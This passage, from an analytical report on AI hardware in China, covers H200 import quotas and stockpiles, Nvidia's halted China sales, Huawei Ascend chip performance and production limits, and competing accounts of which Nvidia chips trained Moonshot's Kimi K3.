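| Approved by Washington in the same period | 879,868, including AMD chips | 4.4 times | US government records |
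| Stored in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | 3 times | Two unnamed people, Reuters |
| Planned Chinese approvals, July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 | At most equal | Unnamed people, The Information |
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by August 2026 | About 20,000 | One-tenth | Two unnamed people, Financial Times |

So even if Beijing approved its whole reported quota from the Hong Kong stock, at least 400,000 chips would remain there.

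### Nvidia's sales figures and the November halt

Nvidia's accounts provide a check on these numbers without relying on unnamed sources. On 17 November, Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In August, Nvidia had forecast no data-centre revenue from China, as Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*.

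$2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s at the $27,000 per chip that Reuters reported earlier in the year. That is nearly nine deliveries of 10,000, which fits the reports of small batches for several companies.

The revenue Nvidia recorded is too small to account for 600,000 chips that Chinese customers have already bought. At the same price, those chips would cost about $16 billion, nearly seven times as much. Nvidia may still own most of them. This explanation has some support, because the Financial Times reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, and some of these may be the same chips. Nvidia may instead have sold the chips to server makers elsewhere and not counted them as Chinese sales, or the estimate of 600,000 could be too high.

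Kress also said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and that its forecast included none. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

Beijing's limits are one possible reason for the halt, since there was little point in sending more chips to be stockpiled. But Nvidia was also under pressure in the United States. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported heightened scrutiny of the company's sales to China after revelations about Huang. The halt therefore doesn't show that Beijing had tightened its policy.

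When the House committee published the licence records two days later, Nvidia repeated that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. By early December, there were no reports that it had resumed shipments or that Beijing had approved a large import. If Beijing approves more imports, they could come from the chips in Hong Kong without a new shipment from Nvidia, provided the chips' owners are free to deliver them.

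### Three million RTX Pro 5500 cards

Chinese companies have meanwhile ordered far more of a weaker Nvidia product. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards with a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card is designed for workstations and complies with the US export limits. It has 84 gigabytes of memory and is less powerful than the H200, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026).

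Kwon (2026), in a Korean account of the Reuters story, adds that Chinese companies mainly want the card for inference. It performs about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D, which the Cyberspace Administration told companies to stop buying in September 2025. According to Kwon, the RTX Pro 6000D also sold poorly because companies thought it too expensive for what it could do. Nvidia has since discontinued it, and its price in China has doubled.

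Nvidia can supply only a fraction of the new orders. Chinese companies have asked for more than six million cards, but Nvidia can make at most about three million for the whole world in 2027. It told some customers to expect 5 to 10 per cent of what they ordered. Nvidia blamed "outdated" curbs for the situation, according to Stan (2026), *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*.

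Tom's Hardware later reported a much lower share, about 1 per cent of $70 billion in orders, in *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*. At $11,400 each, $70 billion would buy about 6.1 million cards, which agrees with the Korean figure for total orders. One per cent would be about 61,000 cards, compared with 300,000 to 600,000 if every customer received 5 to 10 per cent. Buyers who expect to receive so little have a reason to order more than they need, so the orders probably overstate real demand.

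Beijing has not commented publicly on the orders. A disclosure by Tansun Technology, a Shenzhen-listed company, may indicate how companies interpret this silence. On 13 October, Tansun announced that it would buy 20,000 of the cards. It warned investors that short supply and foreign technology controls could delay or reduce the delivery, according to Kwon, whose account mentions no warning about Chinese import restrictions. If Tansun had expected Beijing to object, it would have had good reason to include such a warning or not to announce the purchase.

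That confidence may be misplaced. Nvidia planned to supply samples in December 2026 and begin commercial shipments in the first quarter of 2027, so Chinese customs has not yet handled the card in large numbers. Customs put Nvidia's RTX 5090D V2 on the list of banned goods about nine months after it went on sale.

The orders are also hard to reconcile with the conditions on the H200. Officials reportedly agreed to let in some Nvidia chips for training on the understanding that companies would use Chinese processors for inference. Three of the largest buyers then ordered millions of Nvidia cards for inference. Either they expect officials to be flexible about this condition, or they doubt that Chinese suppliers can deliver enough chips.

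### Nothing is known about an application by Moonshot

No outlet has reported that Moonshot applied for H200s, or that officials approved or refused an application from it. The Information named Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek as companies that officials had told about the plan, and the Financial Times named ByteDance and Tencent as recipients. Moonshot is not among the four buyers listed in the published summary of the US licence records. These lists are partial, so Moonshot's absence does not rule out an application.

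The H200s that Beijing let in under the July plan came too late for Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July, eight days after The Information described the plan and two days after Kessler told Congress that hardly any H200s had reached China.

Moonshot could still benefit indirectly when it trains a successor, because Alibaba and Tencent are investors and Alibaba also sells cloud computing. It is unclear whether a company with Beijing's approval may rent its H200s to another developer. The US licence rules imply that some renting will occur, since they require applicants to list certain remote users, but the reported Chinese conditions cover only the buyer's own reasons for wanting the chips.

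## Why Chinese chips have not replaced Nvidia's for training

Chinese developers were already dividing work the way Beijing reportedly required for H200 imports, using Nvidia chips for training and Chinese chips for inference. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported in June that Chinese companies widely used domestic chips for inference, but that no developer was known to have pre-trained one of the country's top models on them. A month later, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) found the same split, although domestic chips had just passed half of the market.

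### What training asks of the hardware

Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, which takes more computing power, the model learns general patterns from a large amount of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions.

During inference, when a model answers a user, it produces one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read much of the active model from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. In training, chips process large batches of text at once and do far more arithmetic for each byte they read. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, concludes that Nvidia's lead is therefore largest in training, while Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, competes better in inference.

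Failures also disrupt training more than inference, because the chips in a training run work in step. A failed server may leave thousands of chips idle until engineers restart the run from the last saved copy, whereas during inference some users wait while the other servers carry on. Software faults or small errors in low-precision arithmetic can also interrupt a training run.

Huawei reported that a carefully tuned training run on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips reached 30 per cent of their theoretical speed. Cunningham assumes that a large run on such chips makes progress only 40 to 75 per cent of the time, because of failures, restarts and delays. On these figures, the chips would average 12 to 23 per cent of their theoretical speed over the whole run.

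Much of post-training resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, the model spends most of its time generating trial answers for other software to score, and separate groups of chips can do this independently. A claim that a developer "trained" a model on Chinese chips may therefore refer only to this easier stage. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for part of its V4 model's training, but according to Cunningham, Huawei did not specify which stage.

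### The Ascend 950 against the H200 and B300

Huawei's current generation, the Ascend 950, comes in two main versions with the same processor. The 950PR has slower memory and is meant for reading users' prompts. The 950DT has faster memory and was due in the last quarter of 2026.

The table gives speeds in petaflops, or thousands of trillions of calculations per second, for numbers stored in eight bits (FP8) and four bits (FP4). DeepSeek trains its models in FP8. The Ascend figures come from a September 2026 report by the research group Epoch AI.

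| Chip | FP8 speed | FP4 speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1 petaflop | 2 petaflops | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1 petaflop | 2 petaflops | Up to 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | About 2 petaflops | Not supported | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | About 5 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops | About 288 GB | 8 TB/s |

Huawei's 950DT comes close to Nvidia's H200 in memory but has only half its FP8 speed, and Nvidia's B300 is about five times as fast as the 950DT. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar. A buyer who mainly wants to serve users gives up much less by choosing Huawei than one who wants to train models.

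Not every Ascend 950 reaches these figures. Shan and Patel, who tested a 950PR in October, write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the target specification. Huawei sorts both into grades and pairs weaker processors with weaker memory.

Power consumption is harder to compare. The 950PR that Shan and Patel tested drew about 203 watts when idle, while the H200 can draw up to 700 watts under load. Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as Nvidia's GB300. Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, used roughly three times as much. These estimates are for inference, and training takes many more Ascend chips than Nvidia chips to do the same work.

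Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned for the end of 2026, joins up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack. But data sent between distant chips in Huawei's system passes through several layers of shared links, which can become congested, while every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with every other at full speed.

Epoch AI thinks the large system could suit mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3, because the experts can be spread across more chips and the messages between them are small. But Huawei has not published the network measurements that would show how well the system performs when many distant chips communicate at once.

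Much less technical information is available about other Chinese chips. Alibaba launched the Zhenwu V900 in 2026 and promoted it as China's most advanced domestic AI chip, according to China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026). Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025, according to Cunningham, less than a fifth of Huawei's output. A developer cannot easily combine these chips with Huawei's in one training run, because each maker uses its own software, links and number formats.

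### The software problem

Nvidia has spent years developing CUDA, the software that programmers use to control its chips. Chinese laboratories built their models, training tools and internal procedures around it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. One researcher estimated that moving an established project to Huawei's Ascend chips would add at least 50 per cent to its time and cost, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026).

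The best-known failure is DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model. The authorities reportedly persuaded DeepSeek to use Huawei's earlier Ascend 910 chips, but the company ran into unstable performance and slow links between chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

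Specialists disagree about how far the software has improved since then. Epoch AI still puts CANN years behind CUDA. Shan and Patel call the Huawei ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. Their view may differ partly because they examined DeepSeek's newly released code for Ascend chips, which one of China's strongest engineering teams wrote. A smaller laboratory may find the same chips much harder to use, although it can now borrow DeepSeek's code.

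### Ascend chips can serve users at scale

Chinese chips have had their clearest success in inference. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the code that runs its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips and said the system was already handling substantial user traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in a two-hour sample, half of requests got their first token within 277 milliseconds. The system then produced about 138 tokens per second per stream of text, several times faster than a person can read.

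The sample was favourable to the chips in one respect, because most of the input had been processed before. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input, but the system already had 97.2 per cent of it processed and stored, according to Ifeng's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), so the chips had to process only the rest. Such reuse is normal for AI agents, which repeatedly send the same long documents and conversation history, but a service with more varied requests would need more computing power.

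*DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), published on the Chinese investor site CFi.CN, compared the results with those of an unnamed competing chip. With few other users, the Ascend 950DT processed a single stream of text at 94 per cent of the competitor's speed. Its total throughput was 33 per cent of the competitor's for reading prompts and 42 per cent for generating text. If the competitor was a current Nvidia chip, the throughput figures roughly agree with Cunningham's earlier estimate that a GB300 has about three times the inference throughput of a 950DT.

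A user might therefore notice little difference, but the company serving them would need two or three times as many chips. Cunningham estimates the gap at eight to ten times for training.

### A large model trained on Chinese chips

At least one company has trained a very large model on Chinese chips. In June 2026, Meituan, the delivery and local-services group that backs Moonshot, disclosed that it had trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them for each token. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens.

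Cunningham tested whether the claim was plausible. A standard approximation for the arithmetic in a training run is

6 × active parameters × training tokens.

For LongCat this gives 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or about 10²⁵ calculations. Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 and suggests the older 910B or something similar. Running at 30 per cent of their theoretical speed, 50,000 such chips would need about 33 days, including time lost to failures.

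Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier version of the model to recover from a training failure. It has not disclosed how long the run took, how often machines failed or how much of the chips' speed it used. Its account is technically consistent, but outsiders can't tell how much extra time and engineering the domestic chips required.

LongCat shows that the chips can be used to train a model of this size. But independent tests place it near Google's smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, below the best models, so it does not disprove what an anonymous researcher told The Information in July, that training a leading model on the chips was difficult or impossible. The chips may not be the reason LongCat trails the best models, since a model's ability also depends on its data and training methods.

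Other developers have made large commitments to Chinese hardware. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a report that Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, has finished a one-gigawatt data centre with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to people familiar with the plan cited in *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (TechNode, 2026). Both sites would be big enough for serious training, though the companies may use much of them for inference.

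### What a model like Kimi K3 would need

Moonshot has not said how much text it used to train K3. Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens, the same as for LongCat, and estimates that K3 took a little more than twice as much computation as LongCat. On that basis, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete the main training run in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on how well the chips perform and how often they fail. The same number of GB300s could in theory do it in about five days.

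A laboratory could accept a 49-day final run for a major model, but that run may account for a fifth or less of the computing used to develop it. Researchers first train many smaller models to test designs and data, and each test takes longer or needs more hardware on Ascend chips. A laboratory with Nvidia chips can therefore try more ideas in the same time. Cunningham estimates that a mostly domestic programme on the scale of K3 would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year.

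Moonshot could hardly have trained K3 on Huawei's 950DT. Epoch AI expected Huawei to begin mass-producing the chip in the second half of 2026, and Moonshot launched K3 in mid-July. The realistic domestic choices were Huawei's 910 series and, from early 2026, the 950PR, which has slow memory.

The known uses of Chinese chips with Moonshot's models are for inference. Huawei's cloud service was already running Kimi models on a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips in 2025, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Xiao, 2025). Technology companies now run K3 on Huawei and Alibaba platforms, according to a summary of a South China Morning Post article in Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Nvidia chips*. For training, Moonshot has used Nvidia chips, and the H800s used to train Kimi K2 Thinking came from a stockpile that predated an export ban, according to Chatham House's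 *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025).

### How many chips Huawei can make

Even a laboratory willing to move to Huawei may struggle to get enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million much faster ones. Huawei's 2026 output would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, and Nvidia's would have that of 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power.

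The main limit is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips on top of one another. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce it in quantity. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 production by the source of the memory:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which probably use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can already make in volume;
- 430,000 older 910Cs, with foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in;
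- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the figures for smuggling are speculative. If they are roughly right, only 320,000 of the 1.5 million chips are the version best suited to large models. DeepSeek's planned site alone would use half of those, and a programme on the scale of K3 would use between a sixth and a third.

Huawei's chips have also depended on foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects the foreign memory stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

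Huawei is also limited in the processors it can get made, because it now relies mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Export controls prevent SMIC from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. It fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei can compensate by using larger pieces of silicon, or more of them, but that raises the cost and the risk of defects. Its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, is due in early 2027, and by then Nvidia will also have moved to a faster generation.

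Chinese designers will together supply about 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, including around a million made abroad, against demand for more than five million, according to China Money Network. In September, Huawei put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

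### Horinger and Colossus 2

One of Huawei's largest data centres, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows the combined effect of these limits. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of the site for Epoch AI. They used the number and size of its cooling units to estimate how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much electricity its computers could use. They found four buildings suited to AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, of which three appeared to be operating.

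Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's estimated chip sales to judge which chips the buildings contained. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The true figure could be from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Only two other Chinese sites that they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

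Horinger nevertheless has more chips than Cunningham thinks a K3-scale programme would need, and he rates the 910C about level with the 950DT for training. So China probably has at least one domestic cluster large enough to train such a model. But a company like Moonshot would find it hard to get most of that cluster for months at a time. Cottier and Bye think the campus serves many different customers, and chips set aside for training cannot be used to serve users.

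### How Beijing creates demand for domestic chips

The government has built up demand for domestic chips mainly through its power over publicly funded data centres. The 50 per cent quota for domestic chips began as a guideline for computing centres in Shanghai and later became compulsory for publicly funded AI data centres across China, according to South China Morning Post sources cited in Zafar's *NVIDIA's GPU Software Makes Chinese Efforts To Switch To Domestic AI Chip*. Officials have since reportedly barred foreign chips from new state-funded projects.

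These rules turn public investment in data centres into a subsidy for Chinese chip designers, because the state pays part of the cost of the building and the owner has to spend its chip budget on Chinese chips. Zafar reports that some owners had trouble using these chips because their customers' software was written for Nvidia's.

The reported condition on H200 imports similarly reserves private companies' inference for Chinese processors. A survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies found that spending was shifting towards Huawei, Hygon and Cambricon (Fortune, 2026). These companies mostly run models that others have trained, so they can switch more easily than Moonshot can.

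### Does protection help more than it hurts?

The case for protection is that domestic chips improve when demanding customers have to use them. Nvidia's software improved because leading laboratories found its faults and Nvidia fixed them. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could benefit from the same cycle, and DeepSeek's work on Ascend is an example of how it would start. Sales also give chip designers money to invest. Chinese chipmakers' profits rose by 2,850 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Semafor. Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Shen that Chinese laboratories might develop more slowly in the meantime, but that the country was building a complete AI supply chain, which few other countries have.

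It is less clear how much of this progress comes from Beijing's restrictions. American controls already bar the legal sale of Nvidia's best chips in China, and demand for AI is growing quickly. The technology analyst Rui Ma, quoted by Taipei Times (2025), thought that "market realities do the most to force companies to move very quickly", and that sanctions and policy helped.

More demand also can't solve Huawei's most pressing problem, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. The company already has more customers than it can supply. The profits may pay for new factories, but those take years to build.

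The computing power that developers lose is easier to estimate. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong amount to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's entire output in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that opposes selling H200s to China, calculated that three million H200s would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

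Huawei would probably not lose many sales this year if China let in the chips from Hong Kong, because demand exceeds supply by more than a million chips. But it could lose some of the engineering effort that laboratories put into using its Ascend chips. Epoch AI notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can get it. A laboratory with plenty of H200s has less reason to spend months adapting its training software to Ascend.

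Reserving inference for Chinese chips seems to be the easier part of Beijing's policy to defend. Huawei gets revenue and experience from work its chips already do well, and developers give up relatively little. Holding back Nvidia chips for training is harder to justify because the Chinese alternatives are weakest there. But inference alone may not teach Huawei how to keep tens of thousands of chips training together, so officials who want it to learn this have some reason to keep H200s scarce.

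In December, Yan Junjie, founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, gave its new M4 model 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). His team responded by redesigning the model to need much less computation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. It listed immature domestic chip systems among the causes, along with US export controls and a crackdown on copying the abilities of American models.

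## Which chips trained Kimi K3

Every published account of Kimi K3's training involves Nvidia chips, but the accounts differ on the chips' generation, who owned them and which country they were in. None of the accounts cites a contract, an invoice or any other document.

### What Moonshot has published

Moonshot named two Nvidia chips in its launch post of 16 July 2026, but did not say that it trained K3 on either. One test in the post measured how well K3 and rival models could speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out individual calculations on a GPU. Each model had up to 24 hours to rewrite and time kernels on Nvidia's H200 and on an unnamed "GPGPU from an alternative vendor". In another test, K3 wrote a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip, and Moonshot measured the results on an Nvidia L20. Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3* (2026)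 describes the L20 as a cut-down card sold in China under US export rules.

A kernel test needs very few chips, and as Tom's Hardware pointed out, Moonshot did not say where its H200s were. Still, engineers usually tune kernels for the chips they use. Moonshot also said that an early version of K3 did most of the team's own kernel work late in the model's development. The test therefore slightly supports later reports that Moonshot had many H200s.

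Moonshot's 47-page technical report followed on 27 July. The part on infrastructure is longer than the parts on architecture and post-training combined, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. But Neurohive's detailed summary doesn't include which chips trained K3, how many there were or how long the training run took. Moonshot released the weights and some of its training software but kept the training data private. Nvidia's model card for K3 lists the amount of training text as "Undisclosed".

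Moonshot had been more open about K2. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), names the H800 and says the model was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens of text.

*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that Moonshot wrote FlashKDA, its code for K3's new attention layers, with CUTLASS, an Nvidia library for programming Nvidia chips. The code serves both training and inference. This fits the reports that Moonshot trained on Nvidia hardware, but it doesn't show which generation of chips Moonshot used.

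The four-bit format of K3's weights is weaker evidence that Moonshot used Blackwell chips. Blackwell can calculate directly in four-bit numbers and the H200 cannot, but Moonshot introduced the format only after pre-training and said it had chosen it for "broad hardware compatibility". Engineers can also imitate four-bit rounding on chips that can't calculate in four bits. Nvidia's model card lists Blackwell as K3's supported hardware, but this refers to running the finished model.

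### The White House claim and The Information's sources

In the week after the launch, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot on X of having "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He published no evidence. Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. Kratsios separately accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, but that accusation does not concern the chips.

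In the passage The Next Web quotes, Kratsios stated as fact that Moonshot had bought and used GB300s, but he said only that it had "likely" used them for training, and he referred to Moonshot's models in general.

By 29 July, The Information had reported that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips "including the most advanced Blackwell ones", citing three people with knowledge of the matter. It wrote that this confirmed part of Kratsios's statement. According to Tom's Hardware, the sources also said that Moonshot used Blackwell chips in the data centres of two Chinese firms, and linked eight-chip servers at different sites because neither firm had enough.

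The Information confirmed Kratsios's claim that Moonshot trained with Blackwell chips, and its sources went further than he did by tying the chips to K3. But the published accounts of their remarks don't support his claims that Moonshot bought servers or used chips in Thailand. The use of another firm's data centre suggests that Moonshot rented the chips or paid for a service.

Kratsios and The Information also described different machines. The GB300 normally comes in Nvidia's 72-chip rack, while eight-chip Blackwell servers usually contain B200s or B300s. Kratsios may have used "GB300" loosely, or Moonshot may have had access to both kinds.

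It is also unclear how independent the two accounts are. The three people spoke to The Information anonymously, and its report appeared after Kratsios's post. They would corroborate the post if they worked at Moonshot or its suppliers, but if any of them had learned of the chips from US officials, they would partly be repeating the same information.

### The Alibaba cluster

Around the beginning of August, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had trained K3 on a cluster of about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud. According to Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3*, "multiple people close to Moonshot" said the chips were H200s, which Alibaba denied. The Next Web wrote that Alibaba did not deny supplying the chips but declined to say what they were. Asia Tech Review writes that Alibaba confirmed renting some Nvidia capacity to Moonshot.

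The best-supported fact about K3's hardware is that there was a deal, because Alibaba's response is evidence from a named party to it. The denial about the H200 is harder to judge. Alibaba needed permission from both Washington and Beijing to import that chip, so it had a reason to avoid any suggestion that it already had 20,000 of them.

The denial could also be true, in which case the chips could be H800s, which Moonshot used for K2, or another Hopper model. They could also be Blackwells, although The Next Web treats Moonshot's access to Blackwell as a separate arrangement. People close to Moonshot might easily mistake one Hopper chip for another, especially if Moonshot only rented them.

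If the chips were H200s in mainland China, they almost certainly did not arrive under the US licences granted from December 2025, because hardly any licensed H200s had reached China before K3 launched. But the location of Alibaba's cluster is unknown. The Next Web notes that Chinese cloud companies have sometimes obtained capacity on restricted chips that foreign firms own overseas and leased it to customers in China.

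Bloomberg also cited a person familiar with Moonshot's procurement strategy as saying the company had a way to get Blackwell processors through Southeast Asia. This gives some support to Kratsios's claim about Thailand. The person did not specify whether Moonshot rented or bought the chips, which matters because US rules generally allowed renting chips abroad at the time. The published summaries also do not make clear whether Moonshot used this route for K3.

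### Which claims can be true together

| Account | Chips | Location | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI, 16 July | H200, L20 and an unnamed chip | Not given | Tests |
| Kratsios, week of 20 July | GB300 | Thailand for some; not given for the purchased servers | "Likely" training |
| The Information's sources, by 29 July | Nvidia chips including Blackwell | Data centres of two Chinese firms | Training K3 |
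| Bloomberg's sources, around the start of August | About 20,000 H200s | Unclear | Training K3 |
| Alibaba's reply to Bloomberg | Not H200s | Not given | Did not deny the deal |

The only direct contradiction is between Alibaba and Bloomberg's sources over the H200. Asia Tech Review presents Kratsios's claim as a third account of Alibaba's chips, but he did not mention Alibaba in the passages quoted in the press, so he could have been referring to other machines.

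Moonshot could have used Hopper chips from Alibaba as well as Blackwell chips from elsewhere. The Information's sources said that Moonshot's Nvidia chips included Blackwell, so they may also have included older ones. Bloomberg described the Alibaba cluster as a substantial part of Moonshot's total computing capacity. Alibaba could also be one of the two firms with Blackwell chips, since Tom's Hardware does not name them.

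The location of the Blackwell chips is less certain than their use. Tom's Hardware writes that the two Chinese firms had them "despite the bilateral restrictions", which implies that they were in China. But a Chinese firm can also own a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand, and no published account gives the city or province where the chips were.

### Pre-training, later training and inference

"Trained on" can mean pre-training, post-training or both, and none of the accounts specifies which. Moonshot could therefore have used different chips for the two stages.

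K3's post-training would have been fairly easy to spread over several sites. According to Neurohive, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to produce nine specialised models, covering three kinds of task at three levels of reasoning effort. It then trained a single model to imitate all nine. The general, agent and coding models could probably have run in separate data centres with little communication between them. Moonshot also created more than 51 million isolated test environments for its models during training and evaluation. These run on ordinary processors, not scarce accelerators.

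So Moonshot could have pre-trained K3 on Alibaba's chips and used Blackwell servers for reinforcement learning, where Blackwell's support for four-bit numbers would have helped. No source describes this split, and it fits poorly with the report that Moonshot had to link servers at different sites, which suggests that one job was too big for either site.

Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot relies on Nvidia's H20s for inference, which means running K3 for its users, and that demand was so high after the launch that the company put new subscribers on a waiting list. The H20 has plenty of memory but is slow at arithmetic, so it suits inference much better than pre-training. Moonshot's use of H20s to serve K3 is not evidence about which chips it used to train the model.

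Other companies' experience with K3 is also limited to inference. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model is too large for one eight-chip B200 server but fits on an eight-chip B300 server. Training needs far more memory, because the chips also have to store corrections to the model's weights, intermediate results and other working data.

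### How to divide one training run between data centres

Engineers can divide a large training run by copies, layers or experts, and they usually combine all three:

- **Copies (data parallelism).** Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains on different text. At the end of every training step, the groups combine the corrections they have calculated, so that all copies stay identical.
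- **Layers (pipeline parallelism).** Each group holds some of the model's layers. It processes the text and passes its results to the group with the next layers. The corrections later travel back in the opposite direction.
- **Experts (expert parallelism).** Each chip holds some of the experts in a layer. The chips send each token to the experts chosen for it and then collect the results, and they repeat this in almost every layer.

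According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), Moonshot split K2's layers into 16 stages and its experts into 16 groups, and added copies of the model as more chips became available. Each copy therefore occupied 256 chips, or 32 eight-chip servers. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on training methods, notes that this split also helped Moonshot run its optimiser, the procedure that updates the model's parameters, with very little communication between chips.

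Data travels more slowly between servers than inside them. In the H800 cluster that *TopoEP* (2026) describes, each chip can send about 200 gigabytes per second to other chips in its server and about 50 to other servers. All traffic between two data centres shares the fibre connecting them, which usually has much less capacity than the combined links inside either one.

Software reduces the delay by sending data while the chips are still calculating. This works only if the transfer takes no longer than the calculation. *InfiX-V1* (2026), which describes training on a limited cluster, reports that communication "cannot always be hidden behind computation" even within a single site.

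K3's published dimensions allow a rough estimate of how much data would have to travel between two sites. The estimate here assumes that each site holds half the chips, one training step covers 60 million tokens, and every number takes two bytes. Moonshot's actual step size for K3 is not public.

| Divided between the sites | What crosses the link | Data each way per step |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Corrections for 2.8 trillion parameters | About 5.6 terabytes |
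| Layers | Five sets of 7,168 numbers per token | About 4.3 terabytes |
| Experts | 3,584 numbers per token for each remote expert, in 92 layers | About 630 terabytes |

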